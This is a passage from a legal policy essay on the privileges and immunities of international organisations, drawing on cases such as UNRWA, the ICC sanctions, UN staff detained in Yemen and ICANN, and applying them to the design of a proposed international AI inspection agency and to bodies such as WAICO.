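The inspectors' immunities did not help here, because they stop a state from arresting an inspector or reading the inspector's papers but do not require it to let inspectors into a site. The Agency will hold the locations and weak points of data centres that a rival might want to attack, so its founders should decide beforehand what a state must provide after an attack. They could require a written inventory within thirty days, seals and cameras within sixty, and in-person visits later. The IAEA is now asking Iran for "technical and gradual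 measures" of this kind, but no text obliges Iran to agree.

### Israel and the relief agency

UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, runs schools and clinics in Gaza, the West Bank and neighbouring countries. The General Assembly created it in 1949 as part of the UN, so it relies on the UN's immunities. Israel joined the 1946 convention on UN privileges and immunities in 1949, and the convention binds a state for as long as it stays in the UN.

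In October 2024 Israel's parliament passed two laws against UNRWA. One banned the agency from operating in territory Israel regards as its own, including East Jerusalem. The other barred Israeli officials from any contact with it, which makes it hard for the agency to get visas and permits. Israel argued that Hamas had infiltrated UNRWA. A UN investigation had found that nine employees might have taken part in the attack of 7 October 2023, and UNRWA ended their contracts.

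The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what obligations Israel had toward the UN in the occupied Palestinian territory. On 22 October 2025 the Court answered, by a large majority, that Israel must respect the immunities of the UN and its staff, including those of UNRWA, and must not interfere with UN premises even during an armed conflict. It also found that Israel had not substantiated its claim that a significant part of UNRWA's workforce belonged to Hamas. Israel had not agreed in advance to treat the advisory opinion as decisive, and rejected it.

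The dispute escalated in December 2025, when Israeli police entered UNRWA's compound in East Jerusalem over unpaid municipal taxes and parliament passed a law that cut off water and power to UNRWA's buildings and declared that the agency had no immunity. In January 2026 bulldozers demolished buildings in the compound. That month Secretary-General Guterres also warned Prime Minister Netanyahu that he might take the dispute back to the Court, this time under the convention.

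Ten Palestinian residents and two rights groups have challenged the laws in Israel's High Court. UNRWA is not a petitioner, as The Jerusalem Post's *High Court to hear challenge to laws restricting UNRWA operations* notes. The residents relied on their own rights to schooling, health care and aid. In August 2026 the judges questioned the petition's factual claims, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court questions claims of petition against UNRWA restrictions*. The residents may have a better chance than the UN would, since a judge can rule on the services they lose without deciding what Israel owes the UN.

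UNRWA did better in New York, where its immunity has so far been upheld. Victims of the 7 October attack and their relatives sued it there in 2024 for at least $1 billion, alleging that it had paid its staff in Gaza in dollars knowing that Hamas would profit from changing the money. The Biden administration told the court that UNRWA was immune. In April 2025 the Trump administration reversed that position, arguing that UNRWA was not really part of the UN and so could not use the UN's convention. Judge Analisa Torres rejected this argument and dismissed the case against the agency in September 2025. The plaintiffs appealed.

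The dispute was partly about drafting. The 1949 resolution that set up UNRWA calls on the governments concerned to grant it "privileges, immunities, exemptions and facilities", which left room to argue that UNRWA did not already share the UN's. If an international AI agency creates a testing centre or regional office, the agency's treaty should list it by name as part of the agency.

A legal win in one country did not protect UNRWA elsewhere. In July 2026, President Trump's Board of Peace declared that "UNRWA has no place in the new Gaza". Human Rights Watch's *UNRWA is Irreplaceable in Gaza* (2026) urged governments to disregard the statement.

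### Detained staff in Yemen

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls Yemen's capital and much of the north, have been detaining UN employees since 2021. They took thirteen in raids in June 2024 and dozens more in 2025. Most of the detainees are Yemenis. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for release of personnel detained by Houthis in Yemen* (2026) quotes the UN's legal position that its staff, "including those who are nationals of Yemen", are immune for their official acts.

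The Houthis accuse the detainees of spying for the United States and Israel, and argue that immunity does not cover espionage. They have not denied that the 1946 convention exists. Their argument is generally right, because spying is not part of a relief worker's job. But after the Cumaraswamy opinion, the Secretary-General's finding that someone was doing UN work carries great weight, and a captor who decides that question alone removes the protection altogether. In August 2026 the Houthis passed at least six detainees to a special criminal prosecutor in Sanaa, among them a UN employee and a UN consultant (Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026)).

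The UN has almost no remedy for the detention of its staff in Yemen. Yemen is a party to the convention, but the Houthis, rather than the government that represents Yemen abroad, are holding the staff. No court can order the Houthis to appear. The UN moved its senior official from Sanaa to Aden in 2025 and cut back its work in the north. The cuts hurt people who relied on the UN for food more than they hurt the Houthis.

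In late October 2026, the Houthis released the body of Mohammad el Shami, one of the UN employees they had seized in June 2024. His family had only recently learned of his death. Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026) reports that he was the second UN employee to die in Houthi detention. Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026) reports that the Houthis still held about 70 UN staff in November.

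The Agency would probably inspect data centres in functioning states and not in war zones, but its local staff would still be more exposed to detention than its foreign staff. Foreign inspectors go home after a week, but M's security service can still arrest an interpreter who lives in M. The Agency should hire few local staff for sensitive work, and should decide before it opens an office whether it would suspend inspections over one arrest.

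### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The United States never joined the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. It objects to the Court's claim of jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states, including American soldiers and, since the Court issued an arrest warrant for Netanyahu in November 2024, an ally's leader. The United States has promised the Court no immunities, so the Court cannot accuse it of violating any, and the Agency would be in the same position with P.

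In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people who help the International Criminal Court investigate Americans or US allies. According to the Court's own figures, reported in ABC57's *US sanctions ICC president and senior prosecutor*, by August 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of the Court's eighteen judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former prosecutor and a staff member. The people sanctioned lost accounts and the use of their bank cards, even in Europe. Karim Khan, then the prosecutor, lost his Microsoft email account in 2025, though Microsoft denied having cut off the Court. Later that year the Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

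On 9 October 2026 the United States put the Court itself on its sanctions list. Any property the Court has in the United States, or that is held by an American person or company anywhere, is blocked unless a licence or exception applies, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog. American companies have six months to end their dealings with the Court, and the Court loses the use of dollars, according to Quell's *‘Piece by piece’* (2026). The sanctions are due to take full effect on 7 April 2027.

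The measure is narrower than announced. On the same day, the Treasury issued four general licences, listed in OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026), and one of them covers telecommunications and enterprise software. According to the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, as relayed by the Russian outlet Sputnik in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), this licence has no end date and lets American firms keep supplying and maintaining the Court's software. If that report is right, the Court may keep its software after April but lose most of its banking.

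A licence offers the Court little protection. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), points out that the US government can withdraw one at any time. He also expects companies to drop the Court without being told to, because the business isn't worth the risk. In early 2025, a Court official said that over ninety per cent of the Court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies.

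Three of the Court's judges are suing in the United States to overturn the sanctions on them and the underlying order (MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*). The Court's other remedies depend on its member states. The EU has a blocking statute, a law that can forbid European companies to obey listed foreign sanctions, and Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, wants the European Commission to apply it before the licence for winding down expires. Sexton doubts it would work, since a bank that must choose between a European fine and losing access to the American financial system will pay the fine. Experience supports this doubt, as the EU used the statute in 2018 against renewed American sanctions on Iran and most large European firms left Iran anyway. The statute could still help a little by giving a small supplier with no American business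 a reason to keep working with the Court.

The foreign minister of the Netherlands, which hosts the Court, urged the other members in early December to prepare concrete measures to keep the Court working (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands urges ICC member states to unite against US sanctions*, 2026). On 7 December all 125 members agreed to set up a contact group of up to eleven states, including the Netherlands, to negotiate with the United States. They did not adopt US demands to limit whom the Court may investigate (van den Berg, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*, 2026).

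The United States wants to dismantle the International Criminal Court, but JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) notes that only the Court's members can dissolve it. Its legal personality is therefore not in danger. But a state could still disable the Court by stopping it from paying its staff, without searching its buildings or arresting its judges.

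### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaty bodies, 31 of them connected with the UN. The list included the UN climate convention and IRENA, the renewable energy agency. Two weeks later, in a separate withdrawal, the United States left the World Health Organization after a year's notice.

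States can usually withdraw from an international organisation lawfully. Most founding treaties allow it after a notice period, and the state's main duty is to pay what is due until then. Congress made payment a condition of withdrawal when it approved US membership of the World Health Organization in 1948, but the United States left owing about $260 million. The organisation's constitution lets it suspend the voting rights of a member that does not pay, but this has no effect on a state that has already left.

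An organisation that relies on the American statute of 1945 to protect an office or bank account in New York could also lose that protection soon after the United States withdraws, because the statute requires American participation. The Agency's treaty should therefore bind members to some duties after they leave. Records made during membership would stay inviolable, former inspectors would keep their immunity for past official acts, and the Agency would have two years to remove its equipment.

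The loss of a member's contributions matters at least as much. If fifty members pay the Agency 2 million dollars each, one departure costs it 2 per cent of its income. On the UN's current scale, the United States pays 22 per cent and China about 20, so if the Agency used that scale, either could force mass dismissals by leaving. Equal shares would be safer, though poor members would fairly object to paying as much as rich ones. Capping each member's share at 10 per cent might be an acceptable compromise.

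### What the promises are worth

These cases suggest that immunities are only as strong as the members' interest in them. The IAEA had a clear treaty, UNRWA had both a clear treaty and the Court's opinion, and the UN in Yemen has the support of nearly every government. All three still lost what their immunities or right of access were meant to secure. When a government's leaders would rather break their obligations than honour them, the organisation can only describe the breach.

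The other view is that a legal promise makes interference harder and therefore rarer. The court cases in New York in 1988, Malaysia in 2000 and New York in 2025 fit this view. In each, a national judge applied a treaty against people far more powerful than the organisation, and in both New York cases against the judge's own government. Lower-ranking officials mostly follow the rules they have, and a written immunity gives them a rule to follow. Cases that make the news are also a poor sample, because routine compliance, such as a tax office reading the agreement and closing the file, goes unreported.

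I would not choose between these, and the evidence does not require it.

Immunities protect an organisation well against prosecutors, customs offices and private plaintiffs, but poorly against a head of government determined to act against it. They offer no protection against measures that breach no commitment, such as withdrawing or frightening the organisation's suppliers. An AI body should plan for these measures first.

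### Where to put the seat, the money and the computers

The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and American companies design most of the advanced chips. A seat in either country would put the Agency near the companies it inspects. It would also give that country's government control over visas for its rival's inspectors, and the Arafat case suggests it might refuse them. A third state is the better choice for H, with a small permanent office in each of the two countries.

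The International Criminal Court, however, has a willing host in a rich third state, and American sanctions still reached it through its bank and its software. Being hosted by H would therefore not be enough to protect the Agency. The founders should ask each candidate host what it would do if a large power sanctioned the Agency, and prefer one that writes its answer into the headquarters agreement.

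The most useful protection for the Agency's money would be an account at H's central bank, in H's currency. A commercial bank, even a Swiss one, needs dollars and will protect its access to them. Sanctioning a friendly country's central bank would be a much bigger step than sanctioning an inspectorate. The Court got six months to wind down its American business, so the Agency might keep at least six months' spending in the central bank account, or 50 million dollars on an annual budget of 100 million. Members would complain about so much idle money.

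Office software is the easy part, because the Agency can start with open-source programs on its own machines. That is much cheaper than switching under threat, as the Court had to. The Agency should keep one of its encrypted backups with a provider that neither the US nor the Chinese government can give orders to.

Chips are harder to secure because the best ones have no neutral supplier. The Agency will need American chips to run American models as their makers do, and probably Chinese chips for some Chinese models. Chips already in the laboratory would keep working after a ban, but repairs and software updates would stop. The Agency could buy enough spares of each kind in advance to finish the tests under way, and ask the American and Chinese governments for export licences that they can cancel only with a year's notice. A member state could write that notice period into its law, but a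 government outside the treaty would have no reason to do so.

None of this would save an Agency that both the United States and China wanted to be rid of. But the Agency would have an advantage over the UN, because each country would admit inspectors largely in return for the other doing so, and would lose its view of the other by expelling them. Iran had no such stake in the IAEA's work. The same link could also make the whole arrangement collapse quickly if one country suspended inspections and the other did the same the next day. The treaty should therefore make the second country wait ninety days before responding in kind, with the Agency still inspecting there in the meantime.

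## Bodies that borrow their status or have none

The Agency could wait nine years before even a minority of its member states give it detailed protection. Governments that want an AI body sooner can put it inside an organisation that already has immunities, or link their national testing institutes without creating a new legal entity. They can also register a foundation or company in one country and ask other states to protect it. Many current international AI bodies are hosted by an older organisation or are networks of national offices.

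### The UN's AI panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts publish a yearly report on what research shows about AI. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days at which the panel presents that report. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) places both "within the United Nations", so neither is a legal person. The UN signs the panel's contracts, owns its files and would be the defendant in any lawsuit. But the UN's immunities covered the panel from its first day in all 162 states parties to the 1946 convention. The wording also leaves less room than UNRWA's founding text did to argue that the panel is not part of the UN.

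The resolution does not mention immunities, so the status of the 40 members has to be inferred. They are almost certainly experts on mission. Under the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), people can have that status without a contract if a UN organ designates them to carry out a task. Members of the International Law Commission have it on this basis, and the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The panel's members are not staff, because the resolution excludes UN employees, and the UN's *Open Call for Candidates* describes the position as unpaid.

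If the panel reports that a company understated the dangers of its model, and the company sues the professor who drafted that finding, the professor is immune in every state party to the convention, including the professor's own, unless that state has made a relevant reservation. The United States voted against the appointments, which passed by 117 votes to 2, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. It must still give this immunity to any American member, because its reservations for its own citizens cover only taxes and national service.

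Members have other jobs, so it can be hard to tell whether they were acting in their official role. Yoshua Bengio, one of the two co-chairs, is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that does AI research, and he could comment on a company's model in an interview in either role. Under the 2002 regulations, the Secretary-General alone decides whether immunity exists and whether to waive it. The Secretary-General may consider the General Assembly's views but need not follow them.

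The status also requires experts on mission to promise not to take instructions from any government. They must either sell any financial interest that could benefit from their position or stand aside from the matter. Any financial statements they file with the Secretary-General stay confidential. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, want the members' declarations of interest published. They also object that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts, and that its secretariat is based in a UN office that has its own policies to promote.

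Immunity does not answer these criticisms, because it can stop a government from punishing a panel member but cannot make the member independent of that government. Ukraine abstained in the vote because it was concerned about the Russian expert's links with Russian state institutions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

The panel got its protection quickly partly because it poses no threat to anyone. It reviews existing research on non-military AI, and the United Nations' *FAQ* states that the panel will not set rules or enforce standards. No state has agreed to let it inspect anything. The General Assembly may also decide in its 2027–28 session whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

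At the Dialogue, government delegates have their usual immunity for official acts, but company representatives who speak there normally have none.

### The Hague centre's host agreement

The UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, is based in Turin and has a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague. The centre studies how AI and robotics affect crime, justice and security, according to NL Host Nation's *The Netherlands as host country for UN organisations*. Its legal position comes from the *Host State Agreement* (Tractatenblad, 2017), which the UN and the Netherlands signed on 7 September 2017 and which took effect that day. The Dutch parliament did not have to approve the agreement because a 1947 statute approving the UN's immunities convention already allowed for such agreements, but the Agency's host agreement would have no such statute behind it.

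Article 4 gives the centre "full juridical personality in the host State", so it can rent an office, own computers and sue in its own name. This legal capacity is only domestic. The UN, not the centre, is the party to the agreement.

**Premises and utilities (Articles 6, 7 and 9).** Dutch officials may not enter without consent. The agreement presumes consent in an emergency only if officials cannot reach the head of the centre or a deputy in time, a narrower presumption than in the British texts. Police who thought a model was breaking out of a test would have to try to contact one of them first. The Netherlands must also guard the surroundings and, if power or communications fail, give the centre the same priority as essential government agencies.

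**Local law (Article 8).** Dutch law applies on the premises unless it is inconsistent with UN rules that the centre needs for its work. If the two sides disagree whether a conflict exists, the UN rule applies until they settle the dispute. This rule is harmless in an office, but in a laboratory that runs hazardous models it could suspend the host's containment rules as soon as the laboratory claimed a conflict. ITER's promise to obey French safety law is a much better model for the Agency.

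**Lawsuits, records and messages (Articles 11 to 13).** The centre has the UN's usual immunity from lawsuits and seizure. Its documents are inviolable "in whatever form" and whoever holds them, and so are its official electronic communications. The agreement does not name software or model weights, but it counts intellectual property that the centre holds or administers in the Netherlands as the centre's property, which cannot be searched or seized. A company's weights held by the centre would probably be protected, whether they were on the centre's own servers there or on a Dutch cloud provider's machines.

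**Taxes and trade (Articles 14 to 16).** The tax and currency terms are standard. Article 16 exempts the centre's official imports and exports from all restrictions, as IRENA's agreement does. A host with export controls on AI equipment is unlikely to offer the Agency the same exemption.

**People (Articles 17 to 23).** The head of the centre has the status of an ambassador, and senior staff have the status of diplomats. Junior staff have the same status as an embassy's technical and service employees. Dutch nationals and permanent residents have far fewer privileges and immunities, mainly immunity for official acts and tax-free salaries. Experts on mission carry a dated certificate. Even locally hired workers paid by the hour are immune for official acts.

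Interns have no protection. In AI research, students often do demanding technical work, so a company that could not sue the centre over a test might sue the intern who ran it. The Agency should give these students staff contracts.

**Disputes (Articles 33 and 34).** UNICRI must provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private law claims, but the same promise did not help the cholera victims in Haiti. The Netherlands has stronger protection because either side can demand binding arbitration if three months of talks fail. If the other side does not name an arbitrator within thirty days, the President of the International Court of Justice can do so. A state therefore cannot block arbitration by refusing to name an arbitrator, as it can under the UN's agreement with the United States.

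**Ending the agreement (Article 38).** The agreement ends by mutual consent, when the centre leaves the country, or when the centre's mandate is complete. Neither side can end it just by giving notice. Immunity for past official acts continues after the agreement ends.

This agreement would be a good first draft for the Agency and H if Articles 8, 16, 21 and 33 were rewritten. It would not cover an inspector in M, because it applies only in the European part of the Netherlands. UNICRI's staff can rely on the 1946 convention when they travel, but the Agency's staff could not.

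### Guests of the OECD and the Council of Europe

The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 with fifteen members and a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries. In 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI programme. The combined partnership had 44 members, including India, Brazil and Singapore, which do not belong to the OECD. The partnership has no legal personality, so the OECD employs its secretariat and signs its contracts.

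The OECD's immunities vary by country. In its older European members, a protocol to its 1960 founding treaty gives it the protections they had promised its predecessor in 1948. In the United States it relies on the 1945 Act and a presidential order of 1950, and in most other countries on separate agreements. An official working on the partnership in India therefore has only whatever protection India has agreed with the OECD. One of the partnership's original support centres, in Montreal, is an ordinary Canadian non-profit.

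The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU, has produced a binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe (2024) convention creates a conference of the parties, where states discuss how to apply the treaty and report on what they have done. The Council's secretariat serves the conference, and the convention has no clause on personality or immunities. Such a clause is hardly necessary, because each party appoints its own bodies to check compliance and there are no cross-border inspections. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

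The gap would appear if the conference became more active. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists Canada and Japan as signatories, but neither country is a member of the Council or has joined its 1949 immunities agreement. If the conference sent a fact-finding team to Tokyo, a separate agreement with Japan would be needed to protect the team.

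An AI body hosted by another organisation also inherits that organisation's limited membership. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a UN survey of prominent AI governance initiatives, which found that seven countries belonged to all of them and more than a hundred belonged to none. Immunities borrowed from the OECD or the Council of Europe would mostly protect an AI body in countries that already cooperate closely.

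### A network without a legal person

The international network of national AI safety institutes has no legal personality, and no treaty created it. The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members then were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They compare methods and have tested models together.

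A developer that wants the network to test its model therefore cannot sign a contract with the network, and deals instead with each institute or its parent department. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic made their testing agreements with NIST in August 2024, and those agreements did not bind Japan or Kenya.

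The test data is just as scattered, because each institute keeps its own copy under its own country's law. In London, a journalist can request a test file under the Freedom of Information Act, and the department must release it unless it can show that an exemption applies, such as the one for trade secrets. The developer's contract cannot override the Act. A British court could also order the department to disclose the file, but no foreign police force could lawfully seize it in London.

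If a joint report wrongly describes a model as dangerous, the developer has to sue a government. In its own country's courts, an institute has only the protection that national law gives the state. British claimants can sue a department for negligence much as they could sue a private person, whereas American law bars claims against the government over misrepresentation and many policy decisions. In foreign courts, an institute can generally rely on its state's immunity, except for commercial dealings. A developer would sue the member whose courts and law suited it best, and the other members could not end the case by claiming immunity for the network.

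Travelling testers have little protection. A British official who visits a data centre in M is normally immune from a civil suit there over official acts, but M's police can arrest the official like any other visitor. M could accept the visit as a special mission, a temporary delegation from one state to another. In 2018 the English Court of Appeal held that customary international law protects members of a special mission from arrest during their stay, but only if the receiving state has agreed to treat the visit as a special mission. The network would have to obtain that agreement for each visit.

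The testers also have no protection from their own governments. They remain national officials, and a minister can tell them to stop. This makes a network poorly suited to inspections between rivals, but it also makes a network easy to join, because no government has to give up control of its experts or send its secrets abroad. The institutes could therefore start work within months.

### Private bodies with international immunities

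The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private association under Swiss law. It dates from 1863, has no member states and lets only Swiss citizens sit on its governing assembly. The Geneva Conventions nevertheless give it public tasks, such as visiting prisoners of war. In a 1993 agreement Switzerland recognised its international legal personality and granted it immunities, and many other states have made similar arrangements. The 1945 Act is meant for organisations in which the United States takes part, so Congress passed a special provision allowing the President to extend it to the committee.

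In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to let prosecutors use evidence from a former interpreter for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The judges held that customary law entitled the ICRC to keep such information out of court, a protection most treaty organisations lack. They reasoned that warring parties would stop admitting ICRC staff who might later testify.

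An AI testing body that promised developers secrecy in return for access could make a similar argument. The argument would be weaker for the Agency, which is supposed to report what it finds. A new AI foundation would also not have had the time to earn governments' trust that the Red Cross committee had, which was more than a century.

The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, started in 2002 as a Swiss foundation with governments, companies and charities on its board. Until the end of 2008, its staff were formally employees of the World Health Organization and were covered by that organisation's immunities. The Fund obtained its own immunities from Switzerland in 2004 and from the United States in 2006. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, was at first hosted by UNICEF, the UN children's fund, and made its own agreement with Switzerland in 2009.

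Elsewhere both bodies have had to seek protection country by country, as INTERPOL did. The Global Fund drew up its own general immunities agreement, but many of the countries where it funds programmes have not joined.

This form would allow AI developers to sit on the board, contribute money and lend engineers. Governments might find that useful, but they should hesitate to grant such a body immunity. A developer on the board of an AI inspectorate would help run the body that tested its models, and if that body were immune, people harmed by a bad test could not sue it. This conflict of interest does not normally arise at the Global Fund, because a health company on its board does not need the Fund to judge whether its factory is dangerous.

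### ICANN and the case against immunity

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit founded in 1998, has no immunity. It coordinates the internet's domain name system, which every country depends on, but it is subject to American courts and sanctions like any other American company.

Private claimants have used those courts. Victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea tried to seize those countries' internet domains, such as .ir, by serving orders on ICANN. A federal appeals court rejected the attempt in 2016, mainly because a transfer would harm other users of the system. ICANN won on the facts, but an immune organisation could have had the orders dismissed at once. The same year, a disappointed applicant persuaded a California judge to stop ICANN from awarding the .africa domain. All the applicants had agreed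 not to sue, but the judge doubted that the agreement was enforceable. The domain did not go live until February 2017.

ICANN's participants debated immunity for years, and in 2017 a working group considered whether ICANN should seek partial immunity from American courts. Supporters, including Brazil's government, argued that one country's judges should not control a global resource. Opponents replied that those judges made ICANN accountable. The US government had given up its supervision of the domain name system in 2016, and ICANN's new rules let its user groups enforce their rights in a California court. Immunity would have weakened this new remedy. The group did not recommend immunity, and Brazil formally dissented. The group did recommend that ICANN seek general licences from the US Treasury so that it could serve people in countries under US sanctions.

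The opponents of immunity for ICANN were right, because the main risk with ICANN is that it treats users unfairly. Their argument is weaker for an inspectorate, which also has to withstand pressure from the companies and governments it examines. But it shows that immunity has a drawback even when nobody has been injured, because a court may be the only outside check on a body with no member states.

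### A guest first, an organisation later

The examples of the Global Fund and Gavi suggest that the Agency could protect its staff in its early years, when it would otherwise have little protection, by starting as a centre inside the UN with a host agreement like the one in The Hague. It could become a separate organisation once enough states had ratified its treaty and its immunities agreement. Until then, its testers would have the UN's protection.

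The plan needs a willing parent organisation, and the American vote on a panel that only writes reports suggests that a majority including the states with the largest AI companies would be hard to find. The UN would also decide on waivers of immunity and could face claims over leaked weights. Most importantly, borrowed immunity would not give the centre a right to enter a data centre in M. It could develop tests and examine models that developers submitted voluntarily, but it could not carry out surprise inspections until the treaty was in place. Every early contract should let the centre transfer its files and duties to the Agency, since otherwise each developer could block the transfer of its secrets.

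| Form | Speed of creation | Personality | Immunity from suit | Protection of inspectors | Exposure to one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty organisation | Years, and longer for wide protection | Its own | Usually broad, where states have ratified | Strong if the founding treaty spells it out | The host and the largest contributor |
| Part of an existing organisation, such as the UN panel | Months after a vote | The parent's, sometimes with local legal capacity | The parent's | The parent's rules for staff or experts, but no right of entry | The host; the parent's members can close it |
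| Network of national institutes | Months | None | National law at home, state immunity abroad | Little, unless the receiving state accepts a special mission | Each government controls its own institute |
| National body with immunities, such as the Global Fund | Months to register, years to gain immunity | National, and international where states recognise it | Only where a state has granted it | Agreed country by country | The home state, whose law created it |
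| National body without immunities, such as ICANN | Weeks | National | None | None | The home state's courts, regulators and sanctions |

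## What the founding texts of AI bodies say and leave out

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has no parent body whose immunities could extend to it. Its founders signed a separate treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed that day, and by November there were 38 founding members, according to Xinhua.

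"Founding member" is only a political title until the state ratifies the treaty. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standards project in China, describes eight states as acceding after the ceremony. Accession would bind them as soon as the treaty took effect. But *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that five of the eight, including Iran and Vietnam, signed the treaty, so they probably still have to ratify it too.

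China was the first state to ratify the WAICO treaty. Its legislature voted on 6 November, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports, and the decision is a single sentence with no reservation. The treaty needs three ratifications to take effect, according to Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, so two more states could bring WAICO into existence.

### What WAICO's treaty may provide

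The accounts of the treaty cited here mention no clause on personality, immunities or a host agreement, but the treaty may still contain one. Magliveras explains the articles on purposes, organs, voting, money, membership and withdrawal but does not discuss eight others, any of which could deal with status. A list of the treaty's contents from the state broadcaster CCTV does not mention status either, but it is not meant to be complete.

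WAICO's founding text is likely to include an immunities clause, because another recent organisation with its seat in China has one. The founding convention of the International Organization for Mediation, which is headquartered in Hong Kong and helps states settle disputes, contains a chapter on privileges and immunities. If WAICO's drafters used that convention as a model, they would have had to remove the chapter deliberately to leave immunities out.

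WAICO also needs less protection than the Agency would. None of the functions Magliveras lists involves inspection. The treaty confines WAICO to civilian AI and gives it tasks such as training people in developing countries, matching countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, and aligning technical standards. CCTV says that membership will not place unnecessary limits on any country's AI development. A body like this, closer to the old postal union than to the IAEA, needs safe offices and accounts, and staff whom governments leave alone, but it has few secrets to guard and no power to harm a company.

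WAICO's funding could also cause problems. Article 9 lets it accept money from companies and individuals if its Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. It may also keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". If WAICO helped build a data centre in Kenya for a fee and the cooling system failed, a broad immunity clause would prevent the customer from suing it, while a private contractor doing the same work would have no such protection. WAICO could avoid this unfairness by putting an arbitration clause in every project contract.

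### Before and after the third ratification

Until the treaty takes effect, WAICO does not exist as an organisation, so there is nothing to protect and nobody can sign a lease in its name. Whoever is preparing its offices in Shanghai is presumably acting for the Chinese government or another existing body, and has only the protection that comes with that job. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. This rule would probably bar a signatory from sabotaging WAICO, but it does not require the signatory to grant anyone a tax exemption.

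Once three states have ratified, WAICO will almost certainly have legal personality among them, even if the treaty does not mention it. In 1949 the International Court of Justice inferred the UN's personality from its organs and tasks, and WAICO will have a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Immunity is harder to infer. If the treaty does not mention immunity, WAICO would have to argue that it is immune under customary international law, an argument that Dutch courts have accepted and English courts have rejected. If the treaty grants immunity, it will apply only in the three states that have ratified. The other 35 founding members would have no obligations to WAICO under the treaty until they ratified it.

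China's host agreement will matter most, since the staff and the money will be in Shanghai. The New Development Bank (2022), which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded, also has its seat there. Its headquarters agreement starts from the premise that the bank has international legal personality and "should be enabled to function effectively". China has signed such agreements at very different speeds. It signed this one in February 2016, about seven months after the bank's founding treaty took effect. The *Headquarters Agreement* for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in Beijing followed that bank's founding treaty within a month. But China signed the mediation organisation's host agreement on 9 December 2026, more than a year after the organisation started work in October 2025, Xinhua reports. By then the organisation had settled at least two disputes.

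The low threshold creates a problem for WAICO's host agreement. The Council can meet only if two-thirds of its members are present, and it decides by consensus if it can, otherwise by two-thirds of those voting. Magliveras warns that with three members, one vote could be enough. That is slightly too pessimistic, because if only two members attended, both would have to agree unless one abstained. But if the Council has to approve the host agreement while WAICO has only three members, China will be negotiating with a body in which it holds a third of the votes. The Council would do better to wait until more members have joined. With all 38, a decision would need at least 18 votes if nobody at the meeting abstained.

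WAICO will have no treaty protection in states that do not join. SESEC's list of the first 37 members does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any EU country. The American statute of 1945 cannot protect WAICO while the United States stays out. An English court might let WAICO sue or own property if Chinese law made it a corporate body, as it did for the Arab Monetary Fund because of an Emirati decree, but English police could still search a WAICO official's luggage.

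Banking may be a more immediate worry. Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba and Myanmar are on the list, and all are under some form of American or European sanctions. The New Development Bank stopped new business in Russia in March 2022, although Russia is one of its founders. WAICO will probably need a bank that can accept those members' contributions without risking its access to dollars.

### A stronger WAICO

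Some lawyers want WAICO to do much more. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), by Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University, argues for an organisation with the power to set binding safety standards and monitor compliance. It would start with a framework convention and add duties through protocols as states agreed to them. One protocol would create a facility to evaluate the most advanced models.

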